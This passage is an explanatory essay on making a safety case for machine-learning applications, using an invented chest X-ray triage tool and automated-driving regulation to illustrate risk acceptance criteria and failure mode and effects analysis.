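# Showing that a data-driven application is tolerably safe in its intended use, and what failure-mode analysis contributes

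## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A data-driven application is software whose main function depends on a model learned from data, such as a tool that flags urgent X-rays or a detector that finds road signs in camera images. A training procedure fits the model to labelled examples, so nobody writes down the rule for distinguishing, for example, a healthy lung from a collapsed one. The fitted model gets some cases wrong. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) traces these errors to gaps in the examples, wrong labels, a bias towards common cases and accidental clues. One system for distinguishing bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

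If a data-driven application's errors can hurt people, its makers have to show that the remaining (residual) risk is low enough to accept. They draw on performance figures from tests and on failure-mode analysis, which lists the ways a part or a process step can go wrong, with causes, effects and controls. Both support the claim, made with a stated confidence, that the residual risk does not exceed a stated level for this intended use in this operating environment.

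### An invented example

Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year, and 200 of them show a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). Air has got between the lung and the chest wall, and in serious cases doctors have to drain it quickly. Radiologists used to read the images in order of arrival, but the hospital now installs a tool that moves any X-ray it flags as a possible collapsed lung to the front of the reading list. Over the year the tool flags 176 of the 200 collapsed lungs and misses 24. It also flags 476 X-rays that show no collapsed lung. That makes 500 errors in 10,000, so the seller can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy.

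The hospital, the tool and these numbers are made up, but similar products are on sale. The US medical device regulator, FDA (2024), cleared one, VUNO Med-Chest X-ray Triage, which checks adults' chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs. It only helps set the order in which X-rays are read, and a trained professional still makes the diagnosis.

For the invented tool, the claim might be that, with 95% confidence, the tool's ordering seriously harms at most one patient per 10,000 X-rays. The claim assumes that the hospital uses the tool to sort frontal chest X-rays of adults for reading, and that radiologists still read every image.

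In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) quantify the part of such a claim that concerns the learned component. In their example, the probability that a car's traffic-sign detector overlooks a stop sign without giving a warning must stay below 0.002, at a confidence level of 0.9999. The confidence level describes the statistical procedure, though people easily misread it as the probability that the tool is safe. Someone who repeatedly applied a 95% procedure to fresh samples would get a correct bound about 95 times in 100. The confidence level covers only chance variation in the sample, so it does not account for a wrong guess about how often ward doctors catch a missed case.

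### From failure mode to harm

Most of the vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards. *Harm* is injury or damage to health, property or the environment; in the example, a patient goes into shock because nobody drained the air in time. The guide defines a *hazard* as any potential source of harm, which includes the X-ray machine. A narrower definition is more useful for analysis, in which a hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm. For example, an X-ray showing a collapsed lung may be lying unread at the back of the list while nobody at the bedside suspects anything.

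*Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity, as in the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*). The probability depends on several factors, including how many people the hazard reaches and whether anyone can still avert the harm. In the example, 24 patients a year have a collapsed lung that the tool missed. Suppose ward doctors recognise 18 of them from their symptoms, and one in twelve of those who go unnoticed comes to serious harm. Six patients a year then go unnoticed, and the risk is one serious harm every two years, or 0.5 per 10,000 X-rays, calculated without using the advertised 95%.

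*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after every safety measure is in place. If the hospital adds a rule that any X-ray moves to the front of the queue after four hours, the residual risk is the risk with that rule in force. Residual risk is *tolerable* if it meets an acceptance criterion, which defines how much risk is too much. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe product can still carry some risk.

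A *failure* is an event, such as the tool giving the wrong answer on one particular X-ray. It is a *safety-related failure* if it can contribute to a hazard. For the car that has to stop, Kläs and colleagues count a failure as safety-related only if the detector misses a stop sign and does not mark its answer as doubtful. Detecting a stop sign where there is none is also an error, but it does not make the car cross the junction without stopping.

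A *failure mode* is a specific way of failing, which may produce many failures or none. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* reports that, in the data used to develop an earlier detector, about half of the images with a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain, the tube that treats it. The detector may therefore have learned to recognise the tube. Nobody has shown that it did, but this possible failure mode is worth recording because a detector with this fault would score well on similar test images and miss untreated patients, who most need a quick diagnosis.

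*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) sets out a causal chain that fits the same example. A limitation in the training data (too few X-rays of collapsed lungs without drains) leaves a weakness in the model. A particular input, here an untreated patient's X-ray, triggers the weakness and produces a wrong output. If no later step compensates for the error, a safety-related failure results. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is the standard way to record such chains.

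An *assurance case* is a written argument that a system has a required property, together with its evidence and assumptions. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. In its safety case, the hospital would use test results and the four-hour rule to support the claim about serious harm, and would state the assumption that radiologists read every image.

### What "95% accurate" leaves out

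Accuracy gives every error the same weight. Among 10,000 X-rays, 200 of which show a collapsed lung, a tool that makes 500 errors might miss none of the 200 and raise 500 false flags, or miss all 200 and raise 300 false flags. A program that never flagged anything would miss all 200 and still be 98% accurate.

Sensitivity is the share of X-rays showing a collapsed lung that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of other X-rays that it does not flag. In the summary that FDA published, VUNO's tool had a sensitivity of 95.45% and a specificity of 96.41% on a test set of 716 X-rays, of which 242, about a third, showed a collapsed lung. Roughly 93% of the flags in that test were correct. If the same two rates held in a hospital where 2% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, only about 35% of the flags would be correct, because X-rays without a collapsed lung would outnumber those with one by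 49 to 1. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* reports a real case in which 2.0% of the patients had a collapsed lung. With a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, about three flags in four were false.

A tool can also look better than it is when the condition is rare. The invented tool leaves 9,348 X-rays unflagged in a year, and 24 of them show a collapsed lung. An unflagged X-ray is therefore free of the condition 99.7% of the time, but a randomly chosen X-ray would be free of it 98% of the time with no software at all.

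The risk depends on what people do with the output, so even a full count of both errors is not enough to measure it. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated the reading list of a Hamburg university hospital over about a million X-rays. Sorting by urgency cut the average time to a report for a collapsed lung from 80 to 36 minutes. The longest time rose from 890 to 1,178 minutes, because the software missed 18% of the collapsed lungs and some of those went to the end of the list. Making the software more sensitive, so that it missed only 5%, still gave a longest time of 1,293 minutes. It also raised false flags to 20% of the X-rays without a collapsed lung. Each false flag takes a place near the front of the list, so false flags are harmless only when there are few of them. A cap on waiting time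 worked better, with a longest time of 979 minutes and an average of 38.5. That longest time was still above the 890 minutes under the old first-come order, although each maximum is a single worst case, so small differences between them mean little.

In that simulation somebody eventually reads every image, so a miss causes a delay. If a ward doctor instead takes the absence of a flag as an all-clear and sends the patient home, the same miss becomes a missed diagnosis, and the risk rises even though the software hasn't changed. FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter to health care providers, concerns similar tools that look for blocked arteries in the brain. Reports from real use suggested that providers might not know that these tools only set priorities, and FDA warned that using them without knowing this could lead to misdiagnosis,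 injury or death.

### Describing the operating environment

The claim holds only under stated conditions, and "adult chest X-rays in a hospital" does not describe them in enough detail. The table outlines a fuller description for the invented tool.

| Element | What the description states | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults, with or without a collapsed lung | 200 collapsed lungs in 10,000 X-rays |
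| Position | Upright or lying down | 160 of the 200 upright, 40 lying down |
| Equipment | Fixed machines; a portable machine on the wards | 70% and 30% of X-rays |
| Users | Radiologists by day; a trainee at night | 80% and 20% of X-rays |
| Foreseeable misuse | A ward doctor treats an unflagged X-ray as clear | 1 unflagged X-ray in 100 |
| Outside the scope | Side views; X-rays of children | 300 a year, besides the 10,000 |

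The misuse entry is there because ISO/IEC ask makers to consider uses that the supplier did not intend but could readily predict from human behaviour. The last row matters because out-of-scope images arrive even when the instructions exclude them. SmartChest, another product that FDA cleared in 2024, returns "NOT PROCESSED" when it receives a side view or an image of a patient of the wrong age.

Most descriptions would contain the middle column. The right-hand column is harder to fill in, but the size of the risk depends on it. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, tested a commercial product on emergency and intensive-care patients who were lying down, with CT scans as the reference. The software detected 61% of collapsed lungs overall, 97.4% of the large ones and 44.9% of the small ones. If the invented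 tool misses 5% of collapsed lungs in upright patients and 40% in patients lying down, the 160 upright cases yield 8 misses and the 40 cases in patients lying down yield 16, which gives the 24 misses in the example.

Suppose the tool is then used at a second hospital with a large intensive-care unit, where 120 of the 200 patients with a collapsed lung are lying down. The list of conditions is the same, but misses more than double, to 52. Accuracy falls only from 95.0% to 94.7% if false flags stay the same. The relevant figure is the share of patients with a collapsed lung who are lying down, since only patients with a collapsed lung can be missed. A hospital that counts positions across all its X-rays may badly misjudge that share.

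Hospitals can collect such frequencies, though seldom precisely. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,054 chest X-rays from a Singapore hospital: 55.8% came from the emergency department, 29.6% from inpatients, 14.1% from outpatients and 0.5% from intensive care. The emergency department used different X-ray machines from the rest of the hospital. A weakness tied to one make of machine would therefore affect one group of patients, and separate lists of machines and departments would not show this. In Hamburg, Baltruschat and colleagues estimated that 3.8% of X-rays showed a collapsed lung, based on 23 cases among 600. A sample of that size is compatible with a true share of about 2.6% to 5.7%.

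### Why a learned model can have a failure probability

Engineers have long assigned failure probabilities to hardware. Nobody can predict when a particular power supply will wear out, but records of many power supplies yield a failure rate. Software does not wear out, and its faults are *systematic*, meaning that they are in the design from the start and the same input in the same state always produces the same result. For this reason, as Kläs and colleagues explain, existing safety standards set probability targets for a whole safety function but none for the software inside it. According to Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, civil aviation's software guidelines are also deliberately written without failure probabilities, and they require a more rigorous development process where a failure would be more severe.

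According to the consultancy Johner Institute, the 2006 edition of the medical software standard IEC 62304 required manufacturers to assume a 100% probability of software failure, because there was no agreed way to estimate it. The 2015 edition dropped the rule. Under the 2006 rule, the X-ray tool's assumed probability of failure would have been the same whether its model missed 1% or 40% of collapsed lungs.

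A trained model that no longer learns is just as deterministic as other software. VUNO's documents describe a "locked" algorithm that gives the same result for the same input every time. What varies is the input, since nobody knows which patient will come through the door next. Pai builds the failure probability from this. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ arrives, and let $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ equal 1 if the model $f$ gets $x$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then

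$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,P(x).$$

The first factor is fixed once training ends, so all the randomness comes from the second. For X-rays that show a collapsed lung, the invented tool's sum is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40, or 12%. In the second hospital it is 26%, even though the code is the same. The probability therefore depends on both the model and its environment, which is why Pai treats the input frequencies as a key part of defining that environment. Burton cautions that nobody can fully know those frequencies for a complex setting such as road traffic, so any measured failure rate only approximates the rate in use.

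All this applies to ordinary software as well, since a programming error causes a failure only when some input triggers it. Kläs and colleagues accept that systematic faults of any kind add to a system's failure rate, but they treat learned models differently for practical reasons. Faults are very likely to remain in a learned model, and good methods exist for estimating how often inputs will trigger them. A model that misreads some X-rays has no faulty line that a programmer could find and correct, as ordinary code does.

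Because the errors are systematic, they are also unevenly spread over patients. Running the tool twice on the same X-ray gives the same miss twice, and a patient who has to lie down for every X-ray faces the 40% miss rate each time, which the 12% average does not show. Somebody has to suspect that position matters before anyone counts the two groups separately, and a large part of the purpose of failure-mode analysis is to prompt such suspicions.

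## How a tolerable level of risk is set

The claim for the hypothetical X-ray tool allows one serious harm per 10,000 X-rays, a figure that has not yet been justified. Tests can measure the risk, but someone still has to decide how much is tolerable. Engineers have several acceptance criteria for this decision, and the same product can meet one and fail another.

To illustrate with more made-up numbers, suppose that when X-rays were read in order of arrival, delays seriously harmed 2.2 patients a year, 2 with a collapsed lung and 0.2 (one every five years) with some other urgent finding, such as a feeding tube in the airway. With the tool, missed collapsed lungs harm 0.5 patients a year, as calculated earlier. Patients with other urgent findings now wait behind 476 false flags, which raises the harm among them to 0.4 a year. The total falls from 2.2 to 0.9. Suppose also that one serious harm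 in five is fatal.

### Comparing with what exists

French railway engineers require a new system to be *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), meaning at least as good overall as a comparable system already in service. To apply this criterion, they need a reference system and its accident record. A new signalling system can be compared with its predecessor, but many data-driven applications do a job that no machine did before, so they have no reference system.

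Positive risk balance widens the comparison to the whole existing arrangement, including the people in it. For automated driving, it means fewer crashes on average than human drivers cause. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted the idea in 2017. Its second guideline, quoted in Open Road Law Blog's *Driverless vehicles will be here as soon as they are safe enough* (2019), makes licensing depend on the promise of "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The X-ray tool easily meets this criterion, with 0.9 serious harms a year against 2.2 under the existing arrangement.

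Whether the tool's risk is tolerable depends on the baseline used for comparison. If radiographers could mark suspicious images as they took them, and this harmed only 0.7 patients a year, the tool would be safer than the old practice but less safe than this cheap alternative. The baseline may also be poorly known. A hospital that counted two serious harms last year could have a true average anywhere between about 0.2 and 7 a year, too wide a range to show that 0.9 is an improvement.

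### Fixing a limit in advance

Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) compares a product's risk with the risks of ordinary life. European railway practice starts from the lowest death rate of any age group, that of children between 5 and 15, and takes it to be 2 in 10,000 a year. It assumes that a person is exposed to about 20 technical systems, so each system may add at most a twentieth of that rate, or one death per 100,000 people a year.

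If the hospital X-rays 10,000 different patients a year, MEM allows 0.1 deaths a year. Counting every harm under the new reading order against the tool gives 0.18 deaths, so the tool fails, even though the old order caused 0.44. Applying MEM strictly would mean keeping the more dangerous order, because the limit is not adjusted for the harm that a product removes. The figure of 20 systems is also a convention, and assuming 10 would double the limit.

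Civil aviation regulators set limits by the severity of each *failure condition*, which is the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in it.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Clearly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
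| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The strictest "absolute" limit, one in a billion per flight hour, was derived from the safety record of existing aircraft. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and investigators attributed roughly a tenth of these to system failures, or about one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing one in ten million by a hundred gives a limit of one in a billion for each condition.

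To use such limits, an analyst has to put each failure condition in the right class, and moving it by one class changes the limit a hundredfold. For the X-ray tool, a miss is minor while a nurse is watching the patient and may be fatal if nobody is. The class therefore depends on the circumstances of the miss, which a test of the software alone does not record. A model that misses 12% of collapsed lungs also cannot come near a limit of one in a billion by itself, so either other safeguards have to supply nearly all of the protection or the product needs a different criterion.

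### As low as reasonably practicable

The "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) principle is a way to decide whether further safety measures are worth taking. Applying it requires a list of possible measures, with the cost of each and the risk it would remove. Under British law, an employer has to take a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to that reduction in risk. This test dates back to a 1949 court case about a coal mine.

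Suppose a radiographer spent two minutes looking at each of the 9,348 unflagged X-rays. At £50 an hour, this would cost about £15,600 a year. If it prevented 0.4 serious harms a year, each prevented harm would cost £39,000, and the hospital could hardly call that grossly disproportionate. If a further check by a consultant cost £60,000 a year and prevented 0.01 harms a year, each prevented harm would cost £6 million, and the hospital could reasonably decide against the check.

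The ALARP calculation covers only measures that somebody has thought of. Failure-mode analysis contributes directly to ALARP because most candidate measures come from its list of causes and controls, and none come from an accuracy figure.

ALARP also doesn't guarantee a minimum level of safety, because a maker can do everything practicable and still have a dangerous product. Kläs and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best recognisers on a German traffic-sign benchmark got about one stop sign in 200 wrong. A car that relied on such a recogniser would regularly ignore other drivers' right of way, however hard its makers had tried. British practice therefore applies ALARP only within a band of risk. The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, puts the top of the band for members of the public at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000. Above that, the activity should normally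 stop. Below a yearly risk of 1 in a million, the regulator usually asks for no further reduction.

### Requiring two criteria together

In 2021, Kläs and colleagues proposed that an assurance case for a learned component should argue separately that the rate of dangerous errors is below a numerical target, with a stated confidence, and that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

Write $u(c)$ for the rate of dangerous errors after the makers have spent $c$ on safety measures. The first measures usually bring the most, so the curve falls steeply and then flattens. ALARP requires more spending as long as

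$$-\frac{du}{dc} > \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the smallest improvement per pound that still justifies the expense. Call the point where this stops $c_{\text{ALARP}}$. The target requires spending until a test can show, at the chosen confidence level, that $u(c)$ is below the maximum $u_{\max}$. Call that point $c_{\text{target}}$. Satisfying both claims takes

$$c = \max(c_{\text{ALARP}},\, c_{\text{target}}).$$

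With only a target, the makers can stop as soon as they reach it, even if a cheap measure would halve the remaining risk. In a fast-moving field, a target that was demanding when written may be easy three years later, whereas ALARP tightens as better methods appear. But the stop-sign recogniser would be acceptable under ALARP alone, since nobody could make it safer at a reasonable price, so a target is needed to rule it out. If meeting the target would cost more than ALARP requires the makers to spend, they can spend the extra money or drop the product.

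The two claims also need different evidence. Work done while building and tuning the model supports only the ALARP claim. Engineers may search for better settings until they stop finding improvements, and a record of that search shows that they did what was practicable. It cannot show that the target is met, because they measured the model on the same data they used to adjust it. That requires a test on fresh, representative data, and once engineers use the test data for further improvement, those data no longer give a fair estimate. Neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that a set of tests activates, provides little evidence about the target because nobody knows what coverage would make a network safe. Measuring it can still count as a sensible precaution in support of the ALARP claim.

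The proposal does not set the tolerable error rate, which is the hardest number to determine. In its example, a warehouse robot has to recognise whether a person is giving way to it, and may wrongly detect this in no more than "one of N cases". The researchers expected N to come from a positive risk balance but did not derive it. They also conceded that knowledge of which safety measures work for learned components was immature. This weakens the ALARP claim, because nobody can show that the remaining measures are too expensive for their benefit without knowing what effect they have.

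### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum that writes common vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. They cover both systems that let a driver look away from the road and vehicles with no driver. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers have to argue a safety case instead of passing a fixed list of tests.

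UN News (2026) reported that manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and that it must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says that, in a draft of one of the texts, the safety case must also address residual risk, which must stay below the level that counts as unreasonable. This is close to the definition of tolerable risk, but it gives no number.

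Much therefore depends on which human driver the system is compared with. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers explain how they determine and apply it, and no single approach is presumed to be better. One manufacturer might compare its system with a model of an attentive driver's reaction times, while another might check it against a list of good driving behaviours. Both could satisfy the same sentence of the regulation, even though their evidence could not be compared. The forum's working party on automated vehicles submitted a fuller guidance document for the session of 16–20 November 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' list of its contents, that document also covers the structure of the safety case.

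One of the two texts, UN Regulation No. 185, applies among countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The June vote did not bring it into force; under the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months.

Under the European Union's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, manufacturers document that a system is "free of unreasonable safety risks". An annex gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on existing accident data, but manufacturers may justify another measure. At an average of 50 km/h, that is one death per 500 million kilometres.

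### Britain's draft standard

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles that aims to ensure authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads are safer with these vehicles than without them. In the draft statement, published on 17 June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), ministers proposed the minimum standard that the Act allows.

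They argue that this minimum is already higher than average driving, since the average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Nobody has defined a measurable standard above "careful and competent". A stricter British rule would also add to the UN requirements, slow down authorisation and delay any reduction in deaths the vehicles could bring. The department cites the American operator Waymo as evidence that current vehicles can be safer than average drivers. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. The department adds that these results come from one company and may not carry over to Britain.

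The argument about delay holds only if vehicles at the minimum standard reduce harm, which authorisation is meant to establish. The argument about definitions also counts against the chosen standard, because officials found no clear definition of careful and competent driving in the answers to their call for evidence. The Dutch vehicle authority does have a concrete definition for the lane-keeping systems it assesses, which is a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

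Some respondents wanted a number, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but the department declined to set one. British trials are too small to show within the next few years whether vehicles meet such a target. Collision rates also differ between types of road, some police forces have had trouble recording collisions, and the result would arrive only after the decision to authorise. These problems would make a number hard to check at authorisation, but they do not show that the tolerable level of risk has no definite size.

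The draft instead lists ten principles, most of them about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The department reasons that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will together be as safe as careful drivers. A driving test supports a similar inference for people, because someone who handles forty minutes of traffic well can usually also recognise a pedestrian in an odd costume. A learned model might drive just as smoothly for forty minutes and still fail to recognise that pedestrian. Assessors who rely on observed behaviour therefore need another way to find rare failures, and failure-mode analysis is an obvious candidate.

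#### What the public and other respondents thought

The government commissioned the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) to find out how people understand the "careful and competent" standard. It is based on six workshops in three places. The department reports that support for the standard was moderate, and rose when participants understood that the phrase meant better than average. Many found the phrase ambiguous, and they described good driving more readily in terms of behaviour than statistics. Six workshops can show how people reason about the standard but cannot measure how many would accept it.

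The Department for Transport also summarised 80 responses to its 2025 call for evidence. Some respondents thought the standard was too low because it seemed to accept the current number of road deaths, while others thought it was realistic. Sixty-five of the responses came from organisations, including nine from insurance and seven from developers or manufacturers. None came from a disability group or a university. The percentages in the summary are therefore a poor guide to public opinion.

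The consultation on the draft closed in September 2026, and the June text is still the latest version of the statement. ITS UK, the transport technology association, supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), but asked for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. So even an industry body that supports the principles finds it hard to tell from them what a maker would have to prove.

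### Medical devices and the EU AI Act

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, sets no tolerable level of risk. It requires the manufacturer's management to write a policy for setting acceptance criteria, taking into account the law, the state of the art and the concerns of the people affected. The manufacturer then judges each residual risk, and the overall residual risk, against its own criteria. If a risk is too high and no further measure is practicable, the manufacturer may still accept it after showing that the medical benefit outweighs it.

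This allows for a case that MEM handles badly. The maker of the X-ray tool could weigh the harm from misses and delays against the faster treatment of 176 patients. Two manufacturers of identical tools could also set limits that differ by a factor of ten and both follow the standard. European device law narrows this freedom somewhat by requiring makers to reduce risks "as far as possible" without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, so a maker cannot justify leaving a risk in place merely by citing cost, as ALARP would allow.

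Article 9 of the EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices with a learned component. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. The residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, must then be "judged to be acceptable", a term the article does not define. Providers must also test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, but the article leaves the choice of thresholds to them. A provider that reports 95% accuracy without first setting a limit on dangerous errors would not meet this requirement.

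As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, because the supporting technical standards were late. Under the article, the company that wants to sell the product makes the first judgement of whether the risk is acceptable, though the standards may include more guidance on how to make it.

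### What an average can hide

Most of the rules for driving are based on a comparison with people, which encourages makers to compare averages. In the X-ray example, the average improves a great deal, but the yearly harm to patients with other urgent findings doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. These patients gain nothing from quicker treatment of collapsed lungs, and the false flags delay their care.

If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of all patients and faces risk $r_g$, an average-based criterion requires only

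$$\sum_g w_g\, r_g^{\text{new}} < \sum_g w_g\, r_g^{\text{old}}.$$

When safety is judged by net risk, a large gain for one group can offset a loss for another. Many respondents to the British call for evidence objected to this and wanted every group of road users to benefit. Several doubted whether automated vehicles would reliably recognise wheelchair users or people with guide dogs. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* criticises reliance on net risk more broadly, and includes regulatory, legal and ethical considerations in deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough. The law gives some support to this position. A regulator can order a recall for one dangerous defect in a car whose overall crash record is excellent, and a driver who runs a red light is at fault however many miles they have driven safely.

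People who judge the tool by average risk can reply that refusing it also harms people. Without it, the hospital goes back to 2.2 serious harms a year, and patients with a collapsed lung bear more risk so that everyone else is protected. Any change in the reading order moves somebody back, so a rule against raising anyone's risk would forbid nearly all improvements. This reply is strong when the only choice is between the tool and the old order. It is much weaker if a cap on waiting times could remove most of the new harm, because the hospital could then keep the benefit without shifting much risk onto other patients.

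Another way to check whether a good average hides greater risk for some groups is to measure each group separately. The Waymo figures cited by the British government include 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists, so the average does not hide greater risk for any of these three groups. It could still hide greater risk for wheelchair users, because they are counted as pedestrians.

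Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* proposes turning such a breakdown into a rule. Automated driving would have to be roughly ten times safer than human driving overall, and no worse in any single operating domain. The second condition stops a company from hiding poor performance in fog, or in one neighbourhood, behind good results elsewhere. But it covers conditions and places rather than groups of people, so a system could pass in every domain while putting cyclists at greater risk in all of them. Checking small groups is also slow. In the hospital, a doubled risk for patients with other urgent findings means about four serious harms in ten years instead of two, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

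Failure-mode analysis can help here because it can be done before the count is available. An analyst who traces the effects of a false flag through the reading room sees that it moves another patient back in the queue. Asking who that patient is likely to be identifies the group to measure and suggests the cap on waiting times. It does not settle how much extra risk for that group is fair.

The British draft is imprecise about fairness. Its sixth principle is that makers should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The department's explanation is stricter, in that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. A small increase in risk for motorcyclists would be unacceptable under the explanation, but a maker could argue that it was proportionate and so met the principle. Of the 59 respondents who answered the question in the call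 for evidence, 85% wanted a principle on equality and fairness, which is consistent with either reading.

### Who may set the level

ISO/IEC's guide bases tolerable risk on the current values of society, and a product's maker has no special authority to say what those values are. The maker also profits from a looser limit, while others, such as patients and pedestrians, bear the risk. These are reasons for a legislature, or a regulator that answers to one, to make the decision after hearing from the people exposed. Technical experts can work out how much it would cost to meet a given limit and whether a product meets it, but they have no special expertise in judging how many injuries a faster service is worth.

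In practice, several bodies share the decision. British ministers write the safety principles and authorise vehicles, but an automated taxi service in London also needs consent from the city's licensing authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses criteria for that consent, including road danger, congestion and accessibility. A vehicle could therefore meet the national safety standard but not get permission to carry passengers in a particular city.

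Where no authority has set a number, the maker has to propose one. That number is then a claim in the assurance case and needs its own argument, as the test results do. The maker of the X-ray tool might start from the rate of harm under the old reading order, 2.2 patients per 10,000 X-rays, and promise to at least halve it. That gives a limit of 1.1, close to the one per 10,000 in the original claim. An assessor can then ask whether the 2.2 was measured well, why halving it is enough, and which patients are worse off.

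The maker also needs to set the limit before measuring the risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual order, in which an organisation sets its criteria while planning and later judges the measured risk against them. A maker who first measures 0.9 and then announces a limit of 1 has not tested the product, because it could not have failed. A limit set beforehand can still be too generous, but the product can fail it. To test the software against a limit on harm to patients, the maker has to translate that limit into one on the software's errors.

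## How failure-mode analysis is done on a data-driven application

Before the maker of the X-ray tool can turn a limit on harm into a limit on errors, someone has to work out which errors lead to harm, and how. Engineers usually do this with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A small team goes through a product or process piece by piece, lists the ways each piece could fail, and traces each failure up through the system to its effect on people. The team can start before there is a model to test. NASA and the US military were using FMEA by the mid-1970s, according to *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), and it is now routine in car making.

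### Filling in a row

For the X-ray tool, the team might consist of a radiologist, a ward nurse, a developer and someone who runs the hospital's network. They first agree on the scope, which covers the tool and the reading list but not the treatment. Each row of their worksheet starts with a *function*, such as "flag every adult's frontal chest X-ray that shows a collapsed lung, within two minutes of its arrival". A failure is a departure from the function, so if the team leaves out the two minutes, a flag that arrives an hour late does not count as a failure.

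Next, the team records the *failure mode*, for example "no flag on a collapsed lung when the patient is lying down". Its *effect* is that the X-ray waits behind flagged ones, and the patient may go into shock if nobody on the ward notices anything wrong. One possible *cause* is that when a patient lies down, the escaped air spreads over the front of the lung instead of rising to the top, so the lung's edge is harder to see. Another is that the training data contain few such X-rays. The team lists the causes separately because they need different remedies. It then notes the *existing controls*, which are the ward doctors who watch for symptoms and the radiologists who eventually read every image.

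It is better to list the failure modes before considering their effects. Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024), in *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI*, warn that considering both at once can bias the judgement of effects. For example, a developer who is sure that late flags are harmless may leave them off the list, so the nurse never gets a chance to disagree.

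The team now rates the row from 1 to 10 for severity ($S$), occurrence ($O$) and detection ($D$), and multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number:

$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D.$$

The team also rates detection, because risk depends partly on whether anyone can avert the consequences, as *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) explains. A high detection rating means the failure is hard to catch. In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), the occurrence scale runs from a frequency below 0.01% to one above 5%, and the detection scale runs from less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that a failure escapes notice to more than 1 in 5. Suppose the hospital's team spaces the ratings in between by equal ratios, so that each step up in occurrence roughly doubles the frequency.

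The tool misses 16 collapsed lungs a year in patients lying down, or 0.16% of all X-rays, which gives an occurrence score of 5. Ward doctors overlook 6 of the 24 missed cases, or 25%, which gives a detection score of 10. Severity is also 10, because the patient can die, so the product of the three scores is 500.

In a factory, the detection rating concerns the chance of catching a bad part before it ships, but for an application in use it concerns whether anyone notices a wrong output before it does harm. Car makers have a separate variant for this, FMEA for monitoring and system response, which the German car industry association VDA (2025) lists beside ordinary FMEA in a guide to risk analysis. This variant is the natural place to record a runtime monitor.

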